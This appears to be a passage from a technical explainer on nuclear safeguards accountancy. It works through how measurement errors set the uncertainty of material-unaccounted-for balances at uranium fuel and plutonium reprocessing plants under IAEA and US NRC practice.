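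### Separating the operator's errors from the inspector's

The combined figures are enough for comparing the operator's declarations with the inspector's results. Sigma-MUF needs the operator's errors alone, because the MUF comes from the operator's measurements. The statistician Frank Grubbs published a way to separate the two in 1948. It relies on the fact that a heavier drum raises both parties' readings, while an independent error affects only one of them. During a single visit,

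Var(operator) = variance of true masses + operator's random variance

Var(inspector) = variance of true masses + inspector's random variance

Cov(operator, inspector) = variance of true masses

Subtracting the covariance from each party's variance gives that party's random variance. In the example, pooled over the three visits, the variance is 0.047 kg² for the operator and 0.082 kg² for the inspector, and the covariance is 0.032 kg². The random variance is therefore 0.014 kg² for the operator and 0.050 kg² for the inspector, giving random standard deviations of 0.12 kg and 0.22 kg.

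To estimate the systematic errors, the analyst compares each party's averages from the three visits, assuming that the drums had the same true average mass each time. The inspector's averages were 99.5, 100.4 and 100.1 kg, with a variance of 0.21 kg². Random error and differences between drums account for 0.082/4, or 0.021 kg², of this, which leaves a systematic standard deviation of 0.44 kg. The operator's averages were 100.1, 100.0 and 100.2 kg, with a variance of 0.010 kg², but random error and differences between drums alone would produce about 0.012 kg². Subtracting gives a slightly negative variance, which is impossible, so the analyst can conclude only that the operator's systematic error was too small to detect with this sample.

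Impossible results also occur with real data. Burr and colleagues plot the operator's and inspector's readings for four drums of uranium oxide from each of three inspection periods. In two of the periods, the inspector's readings tended to fall as the operator's rose, which, taken literally, would mean that the true masses had a negative variance.

The method works worst when the items differ widely. Suppose the true masses of the drums had a standard deviation of 5 kg. The operator's variance and the covariance would then both be near 25 kg², and the analyst would have to detect a difference of 0.014 kg² between them. With twelve drums, chance alone would shift that difference by about 0.4 kg². In simulations, Burr and colleagues find that Grubbs's original estimator performs poorly unless the items are nearly identical. A modified version that estimates only the combined errors of the two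 parties performs well however much the items vary. Paired data therefore give a better estimate of the combined error than of the operator's share, which sigma-MUF requires.

If errors grow in proportion to mass, as in the fuel plant's error model, a shared percentage error is larger in kilograms for a heavy drum than for a light one. It therefore adds to the scatter within a visit as well as to the movement between visits, so the analyst has to solve two equations together to find the random and systematic variances.

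### Values without enough paired data

For a new method, or one that inspectors seldom use, the IAEA may have too few pairs for this analysis. Experts can then propose a "prospective" value from laboratory tests or a calculation of the known sources of error. This value stays in the tables until inspectors collect enough pairs to replace it. The 2022 edition gives a prospective combined error of 0.038% for the Cristallini method of sampling UF6. That figure is smaller than many established ones, but it is based on only 16 pairs of low enriched samples, and the IAEA expects that it may change. For some gamma-ray measurements of plutonium, the prospective values combine data from Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten analyses from an IAEA laboratory.

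Other entries in the tables are blank. One table covers gamma-ray measurements of the total uranium-235 or plutonium in 18 kinds of item, but it gives figures for only one, a type of research reactor fuel. It has none for residues in ventilation ducts and process equipment, so an accountant must get error figures for these another way.

### The dispute over a single uncertainty

Most safeguards laboratories estimate their uncertainties using the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), an international standard. They write down the formula for the result, estimate the uncertainty of every quantity in it, and combine these uncertainties. This "bottom-up" method shows which quantity contributes most to the total. Alique and colleagues describe a workshop at a US national laboratory where technicians applied it to their measurement of a plutonium storage tank. The technicians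 had been placing the detector 76 cm from the tank, give or take 3 cm. Within half an hour they were surprised to find that this distance accounted for nearly 80% of the overall uncertainty.

Under the GUM, each result has one total uncertainty. At the meeting that prepared the 2010 ITVs, some members asked why the tables should not also give only a total, and according to the IAEA a "passionate discussion" followed. The officials who evaluate material balances replied that they add up many results, and that random and systematic errors behave differently in a sum. The meeting kept the separate columns for random and systematic errors and added a third for the total.

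The 2022 tables illustrate the evaluators' point. Two types of neutron counter have the same total uncertainty, 4.3%, for a single item of mixed uranium and plutonium oxide with less than 10% plutonium. The first has a random error of 4.0% and a systematic error of 1.5%, and the second has 3.5% and 2.5%. For the total of 100 equal items measured under one calibration, the uncertainty is 1.6% with the first counter and 2.5% with the second.

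The two communities spent the next decade comparing their methods. Wuester and Norman (2014), in *IAEA Safeguards and GUM-based Measurement Uncertainty Estimation*, argued that the methods would never become identical, because a laboratory reports a measurement result while an evaluator judges whether a difference is significant. Martin and Krieger showed that the errors of any calibration, which always include a random and a systematic part, fit within the IAEA's model. Alique and colleagues, who came from both communities, concluded in their joint paper that the approaches are complementary and reported that they had been shown to be mathematically equivalent. Some of the disagreement had been over terminology. For instance, evaluators use "bias" to mean an error that persists over many inspections, whereas laboratories use the word without reference to time.

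The two methods can give very different numbers. A bottom-up calculation includes only the sources of error that someone has thought of. For one set of uranium oxide drums, it gave a random error for an enrichment measurement of anywhere from under 0.5% to about 1%, while paired data gave 1.81%. Alique and colleagues also cite an earlier example in which the bottom-up sigma-MUF was 71 times smaller than the one based on the 2010 ITVs. An inspectorate that used such a small figure could face constant false alarms. Paired data also capture errors that nobody has identified, but they can make poor measurement look normal, which leaves more room for diversion into MUF. Alique and colleagues therefore recommend using both methods and investigating the gap between them. The IAEA relies mainly on paired data, while the European Commission's inspectors audit the operator's own calculations and build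 on those.

### Applying a target value to a particular plant

A particular plant may perform better or worse than the target values. The IAEA estimates errors from a plant's own paired data when there are enough, and otherwise uses the ITVs. An ITV that is too low for the plant leads to false alarms, and one that is too high can hide a loss.

Suppose the four large systematic errors at the uranium fuel plant are 0.02% instead of 0.05%. The plant's true sigma-MUF would then be about 123 kg, and an alarm threshold with a 5% false alarm rate would be 203 kg, which would detect a loss of 400 kg about 94% of the time. An accountant who kept the target values would set the threshold at 495 kg and detect the same loss only about 22% of the time.

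Paired data also cannot reveal an error that both parties share, however many visits the data cover. Suppose the operator and the inspector had both calibrated with the same faulty reference weights, and all 24 readings in the example were 2 kg too high. Every difference, variance and covariance would be unchanged, so the analysis would not detect the error. If the shared error varied from drum to drum, Grubbs's method would count it as real variation in the drums' masses. The variance calculation also misses an error that only one party makes if it stays constant over all the visits, although such an error does shift the overall average difference. The average here is 0.1 kg, too small to distinguish from zero with three visits. Grubbs's method depends on the two parties' errors being independent, and two estimates of a chip stock that both start from the same company's revenue would not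 meet that condition.

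## A large reprocessing plant: small percentage errors and kilograms of plutonium

A reprocessing plant chops up spent reactor fuel, dissolves it in nitric acid and separates the uranium and plutonium from the radioactive waste. At the uranium fuel plant, a sigma-MUF of 0.1% of throughput was acceptable because it came to 12 to 18 kg of uranium-235, below the 22.8 kg limit for reliably detecting one significant quantity. For plutonium the limit is 2.4 kg, and a large reprocessing plant separates thousands of kilograms a year.

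Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing roughly 8,000 kg of plutonium. The plant was already in start-up testing when Lyman (2005) reviewed its safeguards in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* Yamaguchi (2026) reported in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* that Japan's fuel recycling plan had stalled. The calculation below is therefore for a hypothetical year at Rokkasho's design capacity.

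### Plutonium in and plutonium out

The balance starts at the input accountancy tank, where the fuel has been dissolved and can no longer be counted as assemblies. Suppose the plant fills this tank 200 times a year, with 40 kg of plutonium each time. At 2 grams per litre, a typical concentration at this stage, each batch is 20,000 litres.

*Sensitivity of MBA structure and KMP instrumentation on MUF* (Janssens-Maenhout, Dechamp and colleagues, 2005) describes the measurement. Staff work out the liquid's density and level from pressures measured through tubes dipped into it, then use a calibration to convert the level to a volume. They also send a sample to a laboratory to find the plutonium concentration, usually by isotope dilution. A chemist adds a known amount of plutonium with a different mix of isotopes, called a spike, and uses a mass spectrometer to measure how far the spike has shifted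 the sample's mix. The smaller the shift, the more plutonium the sample held.

At the output end, suppose the plant ships pure plutonium oxide in 200 lots of 40 kg. Staff weigh each lot and analyse a sample by titration, in which a chemist adds a reagent until it has reacted with all the plutonium. The percentages below are the IAEA's 2022 target values for a new plant with a carefully calibrated tank.

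| Measurement | Random error (one batch or lot) | Systematic error | Systematic error over 8,000 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input volume | 0.05% | 0.1% | 8 kg |
| Input sampling | 0.3% | 0.2% | 16 kg |
| Isotope dilution | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16 kg |
| Input combined | 0.36% | 0.30% | 24 kg |
| Product weighing | 0.02% | 0.02% | 1.6 kg |
| Product sampling | 0.1% | no value yet; taken as zero | 0 kg |
| Titration | 0.15% | 0.15% | 12 kg |
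| Product combined | 0.18% | 0.15% | 12 kg |

The random error of one input batch is 0.36% of 40 kg, or 0.15 kg. Over 200 batches it grows by a factor of √200, to 2.1 kg. The product's random error, calculated the same way, is 1.0 kg, and the two combine to 2.3 kg. The systematic errors apply to the whole year's plutonium if the plant keeps the same calibration. The input and product measurements use different methods, so their systematic errors are independent and combine to √(24² + 12²), or 27 kg. Including the random errors leaves the total at about 27 kg.

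With a sigma-MUF of 27 kg, a loss must reach about 89 kg, or eleven significant quantities, before the balance detects it 95% of the time at a 5% false alarm rate. With random errors alone, the detectable loss would be 7.6 kg, just under one significant quantity, so the plant misses the goal only because of its systematic errors.

### How the error grows with throughput

Systematic errors dominate at a large plant, so sigma-MUF is a nearly constant percentage of throughput, while the significant quantity stays at 8 kg. The next table scales the error budget to smaller plants with the same 40 kg batches and instruments.

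| Plutonium per year | Sigma-MUF | Loss detected 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 250 kg | 0.9 kg | 3.1 kg |
| 700 kg | 2.4 kg | 8.1 kg |
| 2,000 kg | 6.8 kg | 22 kg |
| 8,000 kg | 27 kg | 89 kg |

With these measurements, the loss of one significant quantity is detectable only at a plant that handles less than about 700 kg of plutonium a year. Rokkasho's design capacity is more than eleven times that amount.

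### What the budget leaves out

This budget covers two flows under favourable conditions. Real plants also have waste, leftover material and older equipment.

The liquid waste is the hardest stream to measure because it is intensely radioactive and holds only traces of plutonium. The IAEA's target for sampling it is 5% for both random and systematic error, and alpha spectrometry, a common method for dilute waste, adds 7% of each. According to Lyman, Japan attributed 106 kg of plutonium to this waste at Tokai, an older and smaller Japanese reprocessing plant. That was about 1.5% of all the plutonium the plant had processed since 1977. If our plant lost the same share, its waste would hold about 120 kg a year, measured with a systematic error of 10 kg, and sigma-MUF would rise to 29 kg. Fragments of the metal tubes that held the fuel also carry away some undissolved plutonium, which staff have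 to estimate from outside.

Tank and laboratory conditions have a larger effect. The target systematic error is 0.2% instead of 0.1% for an older tank, and 0.3% instead of 0.2% for isotope dilution with diluted samples. Together these changes raise sigma-MUF to 35 kg. If the plant replaced isotope dilution with a faster X-ray method, which has a target of 0.5%, sigma-MUF would be about 46 kg even with the new tank. Rokkasho's actual product is a mixture of plutonium and uranium oxides, which is somewhat harder to titrate than pure plutonium oxide.

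The budget includes no error for plutonium left inside the plant at the two stocktakings. Lyman describes how such residue built up at a plant in Tokai-mura that made mixed-oxide fuel. Powder clung to the plant's glove boxes from the start of operations in 1988, and by 1994 the MUF had grown to about 69 kg of plutonium. The operator had a purpose-built instrument for measuring the residue in place, but its uncertainty was about 15%, or 10 kg on 69 kg. With those measurements, inspectors could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity, so they asked the operator to cut the boxes open. The operator resisted until the discrepancy became public, then spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing equipment. By November 1996 it had reduced the MUF to less than 10 kg.

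### Expected uncertainties for whole plants

The IAEA's expected uncertainties from the 1970s cover all of this with a single relative standard deviation for a whole plant's balance. The 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary lists the values below. The last column gives the amount of material at which 3.29 times the uncertainty equals one significant quantity, assuming the uranium is low enriched and the scrap and waste are plutonium.

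| Type of plant | Expected uncertainty | Amount at which the detectable loss reaches one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | 11,400 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% | 7,600 kg of uranium-235 |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 490 kg of plutonium |
| Reprocessing, uranium | 0.8% | 2,850 kg of uranium-235 |
| Reprocessing, plutonium | 1.0% | 240 kg of plutonium |
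| Separate scrap store | 4% | 61 kg of plutonium |
| Separate waste store | 25% | 10 kg of plutonium |

If sigma-MUF is 1% of throughput, the plant with 8,000 kg of throughput has a sigma-MUF of 80 kg and a detectable loss of 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. This detectable loss is three times the one calculated from the 2022 target values.

The IAEA's 2022 report says that the whole-plant values reflect what operators could achieve several decades ago and that nobody has revised them, though evaluators can still use them as overall limits. Lyman took the unchanged 1% figure as perhaps the best sign that measurements had hardly improved between 1990 and 2001. But if the IAEA never revisited the figure, the fact that it didn't change is weak evidence about whether measurements improved.

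In some respects, though, the whole-plant values are too optimistic. In the early 1990s IAEA officials acknowledged that biases of more than 1% persisted in measurements of plutonium solutions, about ten times the target values of the time. Lyman also reports that inspectors could measure contaminated plutonium scrap at Tokai-mura only to within 10% to 50%, compared with the 4% in the table. The 27 kg is best read as what a new plant could achieve if every instrument met its target and little plutonium stayed in the equipment.

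The interpretation of a published MUF can depend on which sigma-MUF it is compared with. In February 2005 an audit of the British nuclear site at Sellafield reported a plutonium MUF of 29.6 kg. The operator, BNFL, said this did not mean that any material had left its plants. At a plant with a sigma-MUF of 27 kg, measurement error alone would produce a MUF at least that large in about one balance in seven. A late-1980s analysis of Thorp, a large reprocessing plant on the same site, put the design target for its annual balance at 6.7 kg. If that were the sigma-MUF, 29.6 kg would be more than four sigma. The audit covered the whole site, while each sigma-MUF is for a single plant, so neither comparison can show whether measurement error explains the 29.6 kg.

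### Miller's argument

In a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington research and advocacy group, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that the IAEA could not meet its goal of detecting the loss of 8 kg of separated plutonium within a month at large plutonium plants. According to Lyman's account of the argument, 8 kg is about 0.1% of annual throughput at a plant the size of Rokkasho, while the expected uncertainty of the balance was 1%. Miller's figures imply an annual throughput of about 7,500 kg. Multiplying 1% of that by 3.29 gives 246 kg, more than thirty significant quantities. Plutonium in waste that instruments could not measure accurately would add to the uncertainty.

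The IAEA had already conceded part of this when it used a relaxed standard for a time, called the accountancy verification goal, based on what measurements at a given plant could detect. It dropped the term from its safeguards criteria in 1991. Lyman observes that the change could look like a tightening of standards but could equally have hidden how poorly conventional accountancy performed.

Miller's conclusion does not depend on the 1% figure. With the 2022 target values, the detectable loss falls from 246 kg to about 89 kg, which is still about eleven times the detection goal. Miller's premise that the goal is a fair test of safeguards is more open to dispute. Miller defended it by arguing that the goal keeps the international system credible and pushes states to keep accounts strict enough to deter theft by insiders. Someone who treats the goal as a planning guide, to be met by accountancy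 and other measures together, can accept Miller's arithmetic without concluding that safeguards fail.

Lyman suggests that safeguards accept more false alarms instead, as people have at airports since the attacks of September 2001. But raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 20% would reduce the detectable loss only from 89 kg to 67 kg, and it would produce a false alarm every five balances on average.

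### Better measurements

Miller accepted that the assessment could change if measurements improved. The plant would have to cut its combined systematic error from 27 kg to about 0.8 kg, or 0.01% of throughput, to reach a sigma-MUF of 2.4 kg with its current random errors. The IAEA's target for an electronic balance, the most accurate instrument in the error budget, is 0.02%. If the plant halved every systematic error, the detectable loss would still be 45 kg.

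Taking more samples from each tank would not help, because it reduces only the random error. The systematic sampling error arises because staff draw the solution out of the tank with a stream of air, which evaporates some of the liquid and makes every sample more concentrated than the solution in the tank.

A plant could gain more by making errors cancel, as the fuel plant did when it sent both flows to one laboratory. If staff analysed the input and the product by isotope dilution with the same spike, an error in the spike would overstate or understate both by the same percentage. In the best case, this would remove the laboratory's whole systematic contribution and reduce sigma-MUF to 18 kg. Errors from the tank volume and evaporation would remain, because the product measurement has no matching errors to offset them.

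### Shorter balance periods

A plant can also close its balance more often. Near-real-time accountancy does this without stopping the plant, by combining instrument readings from the tanks with estimates of the plutonium in equipment where it can't be measured directly. If the plant closed a balance every month, the systematic error would apply to 667 kg of plutonium instead of 8,000 kg, and would fall to 2.2 kg. With random errors included, the smallest detectable loss would be 7.7 kg, which just meets the goal. At the older 1% uncertainty, the smallest detectable loss would be 22 kg with monthly balances and about 5 kg with weekly ones. The weekly figure is consistent with Miller's finding that weekly inventories would be enough to detect an abrupt loss of one significant quantity.

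These figures assume that the plant knows its stock exactly at the start and end of each month. Lyman points out that a full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, including the cleanout, so weekly inventories are impractical and the method must rely on measurements of plutonium still in process. Suppose 50 kg is in equipment and staff can estimate it only to within 5%, with a new error each time. The two estimates would contribute 3.5 kg to sigma-MUF, and the detectable monthly loss would rise to about 14 kg.

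Shorter balance periods help much less in detecting a slow loss. Someone who took 8 kg over a year would remove 0.67 kg a month, well below the monthly sigma-MUF of 2.3 kg. Adding up the twelve monthly balances gives the annual MUF, because each month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock. If nobody recalibrates during the year, its sigma-MUF is the same 27 kg as before.

Monthly recalibration would reduce the errors that come from calibration, but not those from evaporation during sampling, which accounts for 35% of the variance.

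| Annual balance | Sigma-MUF | Loss detected 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One calibration for the year | 27 kg | 89 kg |
| Shared isotope dilution at both ends (best case) | 18 kg | 60 kg |
| Monthly recalibration of everything except sampling | 17 kg | 57 kg |
| All systematic errors halved | 14 kg | 45 kg |
| Every systematic error independent each month | 8 kg | 27 kg |

Inspectors could also leave the systematic error in place and estimate its size. They would watch the plant closely while it built up a record of balances with nothing missing, then subtract the average MUF of those balances, the baseline, from later results. If the systematic errors and the throughput stayed exactly the same from year to year, the difference between two annual MUFs would contain only random error, and the detectable loss would be about 11 kg. But a theft already under way during the first year would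 become part of the baseline, and recalibrating any instrument would make the baseline out of date.

### Containment and surveillance

*Safeguarding reprocessing plants*, a 1993 IAEA paper, explains that the agency's most intensive safeguards apply to plants that process separated plutonium. Besides accountancy, these safeguards include seals, cameras and checks that the pipework matches the declared design. Theft would also be physically difficult. Near the input tank, 8 kg of plutonium is dissolved in about 4,000 litres of highly radioactive liquid behind thick shielding, so a thief would need a hidden pipe and somewhere to put the liquid.

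None of this changes the systematic error. With a sigma-MUF of 27 kg, the annual balance detects a loss of 8 kg only about 9% of the time, compared with a false alarm rate of 5%. If surveillance independently had a 90% chance of catching the removal, the two together would have a 91% chance. Almost all the assurance would come from the surveillance, and nobody can calculate its 90% from paired measurements, as the IAEA does for the errors of a scale. It depends on whether inspectors have thought of every route out of the building. It also depends on cooperation, and a state planning a diversion would cooperate less. Lyman notes that the team behind Rokkasho's safeguards called the open cooperation of the operator and the state the most important factor in their success, and that the IAEA shares its on-site laboratory with the operator.

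An accident at Thorp tested several of these measures. In 2001 officials from BNFL and from Euratom, the European inspectorate, had described the plant's near-real-time accountancy as fully operational. A pipe feeding one of its two accountancy tanks later began to leak, and 83,400 litres of dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium escaped over some months. Several safety indicators were malfunctioning. The plant's safeguards staff gave the first warning eight months after the leak began, when they noticed that the plant had received less material than the reactors were supposed to have sent. Confirming the leak took another month. Accountancy found the loss only after it exceeded twenty significant quantities, and Lyman found no indication that Euratom's inspectors had noticed it earlier.

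## United States practice: successive balances and tests of the error model

The United States sets a legal limit on sigma-MUF, which its rules call the standard error of the inventory difference (SEID). The limit applies to every fuel plant licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Each plant closes a balance at least once a year and so builds up a series of MUFs, which its staff can compare with the errors they calculated.

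### Active inventory and strata

Coleman (2023), in *Uncertain to Unambiguous*, describes the procedure at a plant run by the fuel maker Westinghouse. It starts with the active inventory, which is all the material whose measurements could have affected the MUF. The federal regulations, published online as the eCFR, define it under *General Provisions* as the sum of opening stock, receipts, removals and closing stock after the accountant deletes all "common terms". A common term is a value that appears more than once but comes from a single measurement, as with the sealed cylinders at the uranium fuel plant.

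Coleman calls finding the common terms the hardest part of the calculation, because staff must trace every rod in every assembly back to its laboratory results. In a test, leaving the common terms in overstated the active inventory by about 150% and the SEID by nearly as much. The mistake is easy to overlook because regulators judge the SEID as a share of the active inventory, and that share would hardly have changed. But alarm limits based on the SEID would have been more than twice as wide as they should be.

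The accountant then sorts the remaining items into strata, one for each combination of weighing, sampling, chemical analysis and enrichment measurement. The table below lists the strata for the invented uranium fuel plant in kilograms of uranium-235, with all uranium at 4% enrichment. It omits the sealed cylinders.

| Stratum | Opening stock | Receipts | Removals | Closing stock | Active inventory | Net mass |
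|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF6 in cylinders | 0 | 12,000 | 0 | 0 | 12,000 | +12,000 |
| Pellets | 0 | 0 | 11,920 | 0 | 11,920 | −11,920 |
| Clean scrap | 560 | 0 | 0 | 636 | 1,196 | −76 |
| Total | 560 | 12,000 | 11,920 | 636 | 25,116 | +4 |

The accountant then multiplies each relative variance by a sensitivity coefficient and adds the results, as in the earlier calculation for this plant. The coefficient is the square of the stratum's net mass for systematic errors and the sum of its squared item masses for random errors.

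The one difference is that Coleman's formula offsets masses only within a stratum, so it treats one laboratory that analyses both UF6 and pellets as two independent sources of error. For the fuel plant with a shared laboratory, the formula would give a systematic error of 299 kg of uranium instead of 211 kg.

### Error figures from measurement control

US plants estimate their own errors from routine checks on their instruments. For the systematic variance of a scale, Coleman adds three terms:

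systematic variance = s²/n + (U/2)² + d²/12

Here s is the standard deviation of n weighings of a reference weight, U is the uncertainty on the weight's certificate (usually stated as two standard deviations), and d is the smallest step on the display. The last term is the variance of a rounding error that is equally likely to fall anywhere within one step.

Suppose staff weigh a 200 kg reference weight 50 times on the pellet scale, and the readings have a standard deviation of 0.1 kg. The weight's certified uncertainty is 0.06 kg, and the display moves in steps of 0.1 kg. These contribute variances of 0.0002, 0.0009 and 0.0008 kg², which give a systematic standard deviation of 0.044 kg, or 0.022%. That is less than half the IAEA's target value of 0.05%. More weighings would barely reduce it, because the certificate and the display account for nearly all of the variance. The formula assumes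 that staff have corrected any bias the checks reveal. Croft and Burr explain that the uncertainty of such a correction remains as systematic error.

Staff estimate random variances from repeated weighings and duplicate samples. In *Monitoring the Random Errors of Nuclear Material Measurements*, Brouns, Roberts and Merrill (1980) advise them to make the repeats independently, with the same equipment, operators and procedures as routine measurements, and to spread them evenly over the period. Two weighings a minute apart would miss day-to-day variation.

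The rules are stricter for plants with more sensitive material, mainly uranium enriched to between 10% and 20%. The eCFR's *Special Nuclear Material of Moderate Strategic Significance* requires these plants to base the SEID on all control data from the current period. If a control measurement falls outside limits that chance alone would breach one time in a thousand, the plant must stop using the instrument that made it for accounting until staff have fixed the problem.

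### The legal limit and the loss test

The eCFR's *§ 74.31 Nuclear material control and accounting for special nuclear material* requires plants that handle uranium below 10% enrichment to keep twice the SEID below 9 kg of uranium-235 or 0.25% of the active inventory, whichever is greater. The eCFR sets the same limit for enrichment plants, but with 5 kg in place of 9 kg. For the more sensitive material, the SEID itself must be below 0.125% of the active inventory, which is equivalent to limiting twice the SEID to 0.25%, but without a minimum in kilograms.

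These were the limits in mid-2026. The NRC is rewriting its regulations under a 2025 executive order, but its *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists only two rules that affect this part of the regulations, one that gives provisions expiry dates and a proposed one on licensing microreactors.

At the fuel plant, 0.25% of the active inventory is 62.8 kg of uranium-235, so the SEID must be below half that, 31.4 kg. With separate scales, laboratories and enrichment results for receipts and shipments, the SEID is 18 kg and the plant complies. The enrichment measurement on the pellets contributes 44% of the variance, so it should be improved first. The legal limit of 31.4 kg is looser than the 22.8 kg SEID needed to detect the loss of one significant quantity 95% of the time. The legal limit is 0.26% of the plant's receipts, close to the 0.3% that the IAEA expected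 of whole fuel plants in the 1970s.

The NRC also sets a quantity of uranium-235 for each site, and the plant's test must have a 90% chance of detecting a discrepancy of that size. The threshold is therefore the site's quantity minus 1.28 SEID. If the quantity were 80 kg, the fuel plant's threshold would be 57 kg, or 3.2 SEID, and fewer than one balance in a thousand would give a false alarm. If the SEID rose to the legal limit of 31.4 kg, the threshold would fall to 40 kg and about one balance in ten would give a false alarm. Poorer measurement would therefore lead to more investigations, while the chance of detecting an 80 kg loss would stay at 90%.

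Coleman's plant opens an investigation before the MUF gets that large, at two SEID, and begins a formal analysis of causes at three.

### Why successive balances are correlated

After each stocktaking, the plant adjusts its books to match what it found, and that figure becomes the next period's opening stock. Write C for stock, I for receipts and O for removals. Two successive balances are

MUF₁ = C₀ + I₁ − O₁ − C₁

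MUF₂ = C₁ + I₂ − O₂ − C₂

The middle stock C₁ appears in both, with opposite signs. If staff overestimate it by 10 kg, the first MUF is 10 kg too low and the second 10 kg too high. Coleman notes that a healthy series of MUFs therefore tends to zigzag around zero.

A calibration that the plant keeps for both periods has the opposite effect. If the receiving scale reads heavy, it overstates the receipts in both periods and raises both MUFs. Sandia National Laboratories' *Covariance Matrix* combines the two effects. For two successive periods, with separate systematic errors for receipts, removals and stocks, its formula becomes

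Cov(MUF₁, MUF₂) = −(random variance of C₁) + δI² I₁I₂ + δO² O₁O₂ + δC² (C₀ − C₁)(C₁ − C₂)

where each δ is a relative systematic standard deviation. The variance of the two-period total is then

Var(MUF₁ + MUF₂) = Var(MUF₁) + Var(MUF₂) + 2 Cov(MUF₁, MUF₂)

Treating the periods as independent leaves out the last term. The size and direction of the resulting mistake depend on the plant. Suppose the fuel plant handles about as much uranium in the second year as in the first, and starts and ends the second year with 140 drums of scrap.

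In the first arrangement, receipts and shipments share one scale and one laboratory, so their systematic errors almost cancel. The scrap is dirty, and the measurement of each drum has a random error of 10 kg. The SEID is 175 kg of uranium for each year, nearly all of it from scrap. The 159 drums in the middle stock give a covariance between the two years' balances of −159 × 10², or −15,900 kg². The variance of the two-year total is 30,500 + 30,500 − 31,800 = 29,200 kg². Its standard deviation is 171 kg, slightly less than the SEID for one year.

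In the second arrangement, the scrap is clean, the two flows have separate scales and laboratories, and the plant keeps every calibration for both years, so the systematic errors double.

| Arrangement | SEID for one year | Two-year total, if treated as independent | Two-year total, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scale and laboratory, dirty scrap | 175 kg | 247 kg | 171 kg |
| Separate scales and laboratories, clean scrap, calibrations kept | 301 kg | 426 kg | about 600 kg |

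With dirty scrap, assuming independence raises the 5% alarm threshold from 281 kg to 406 kg and lowers the chance of detecting a 400 kg loss over the two years from 76% to 49%. When the calibrations are kept, the same assumption sets the threshold too low and raises the false alarm rate from 5% to 12%.

Some of the positive covariance remains if the plant recalibrates every year with the same reference weight. The uncertainty in that weight's certified value accounts for nearly half of the pellet scale's systematic variance. Using the same assumed chip price from one quarter to the next would have a similar effect.

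### Cumulative MUF

Cumulative MUF is the running total of the MUFs since a chosen starting date. It helps detect slow losses. If someone took 200 kg a year from the plant with dirty scrap, each annual test would have a 31% chance of detecting the loss, while a test of the two-year total would have a 76% chance.

Shoman cites a more general result by Avenhaus and Jaech. At the same false alarm rate, one balance over a fixed period detects a loss spread over that period in an unknown pattern at least as often as any combination of shorter balances. This does not hold for sudden losses, and shorter balances help investigators narrow down when a loss occurred. Cumulative MUF works best when a loss starts early in the series.

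Coleman's plant tracks cumulative MUF on a chart, with limits set at two or three times the square root of the sum of the annual variances. Coleman recommends this method because it is easy to explain to managers and regulators, but it treats the years as independent. After ten years, the plant with dirty scrap would calculate a standard deviation of 553 kg instead of the correct 185 kg, making its limits about three times too wide. The plant that kept its calibrations would calculate about 950 kg instead of about 3,000 kg, so its limits would be about a third of the correct width.

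Another approach is to remove the correlation before testing. The accountant predicts each MUF from the earlier ones, subtracts the prediction, and divides the remainder by its standard deviation. The result is the standardised independent MUF (SITMUF). In the dirty scrap case, a first-year MUF of +100 kg leads to a prediction of −52 kg for the second year, and the standard deviation around the prediction is 149 kg instead of 175 kg. The chance of detecting the steady loss of 200 kg a year in the second balance rises from 31% to 65%.

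Burr, Bonner and colleagues, in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, compare this step to a correction for bias. It carries a risk similar to that of the baseline method for reprocessing plants. When calibrations are kept, the prediction for the second year is almost the same as the first year's MUF, and the standard deviation falls from 301 kg to about 47 kg. But if a steady loss of 200 kg a year began in the first year, the prediction would include almost all of the second year's loss, leaving only about 1 kg in that year's result. Cumulative MUF would still include the full 400 kg lost over the two years, though with an error of about 600 kg.

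### Formula, simulation and past balances

The SEID leaves out unmeasured residues and recording mistakes, which makes them easier to detect when a MUF exceeds its limit. But it also omits any measurement error that nobody has entered into the formula, including a bias that the control measurements do not reveal.

In one case, gamma-ray measurement of enrichment in uranium oxide drums, Burr and colleagues report that paired data showed errors of 2% to 4%, while the bottom-up calculation gave about 1% at most. They call the gap "dark uncertainty". The comparison covers only one measurement method, so it does not show how far off the SEID of a whole plant might be. Burr and colleagues also simulated three inspections, with ten pairs each and no hidden errors. The formulas predicted a standard deviation of 11% for the difference between operator and inspector, and the simulated pairs gave 12%,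 with a 95% interval of 7% to 21%. With so few inspections, a moderate gap could be due to chance.

A simulation can check the formula's algebra. Sandia's MAPIT program starts from the true flows and stocks. In each run it draws one systematic error for every measurement point and a new random error at every time step, then calculates the MUF. The standard deviation of the MUFs over many runs is an estimate of the SEID. The estimate is uncertain by about 14% with 25 runs and about 2% with 1,000.

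This can expose shortcuts in a formula, including MAPIT's. A simulation with a separate time step for each of the fuel plant's 200 cylinders would give a random error of 18 kg, while the program's formula gives 260 kg. The program also omits the covariance between opening and closing stocks, as if the plant had recalibrated between the two stocktakings. This makes the SEID larger, which Shoman calls more conservative. A larger SEID reduces false alarms but makes losses harder to detect.

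If a simulation uses the same error figures as the formula, any mistake or omission in those figures affects both. For example, if the user enters 0.05% for a scale whose real error is 0.1%, both results will be too low. MAPIT also draws a separate systematic error for each measurement point, so by default it treats the systematic errors of two flows as independent even when the same laboratory measures both. The 2024 version assumes one calibration for the whole dataset unless the user divides the data.

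A plant can calculate the scatter of its past MUFs without an error model. The scatter includes the effects of residues that vary from year to year, uncorrected mistakes and unidentified errors. But annual balances accumulate slowly. If ten balances were independent and normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation would run from 0.69 to 1.83 times the sample value. The scatter would therefore have to differ greatly from the SEID before the plant could conclude that its error model was wrong.

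An error that never changes does not add to the scatter. If the fuel plant kept the same calibrations for ten years, its annual MUFs would vary by only about 31 kg, although the SEID for each is 301 kg. The shared error would push the average MUF away from zero. A steady theft would do the same, so the average alone does not show whether the cause is theft or bias.

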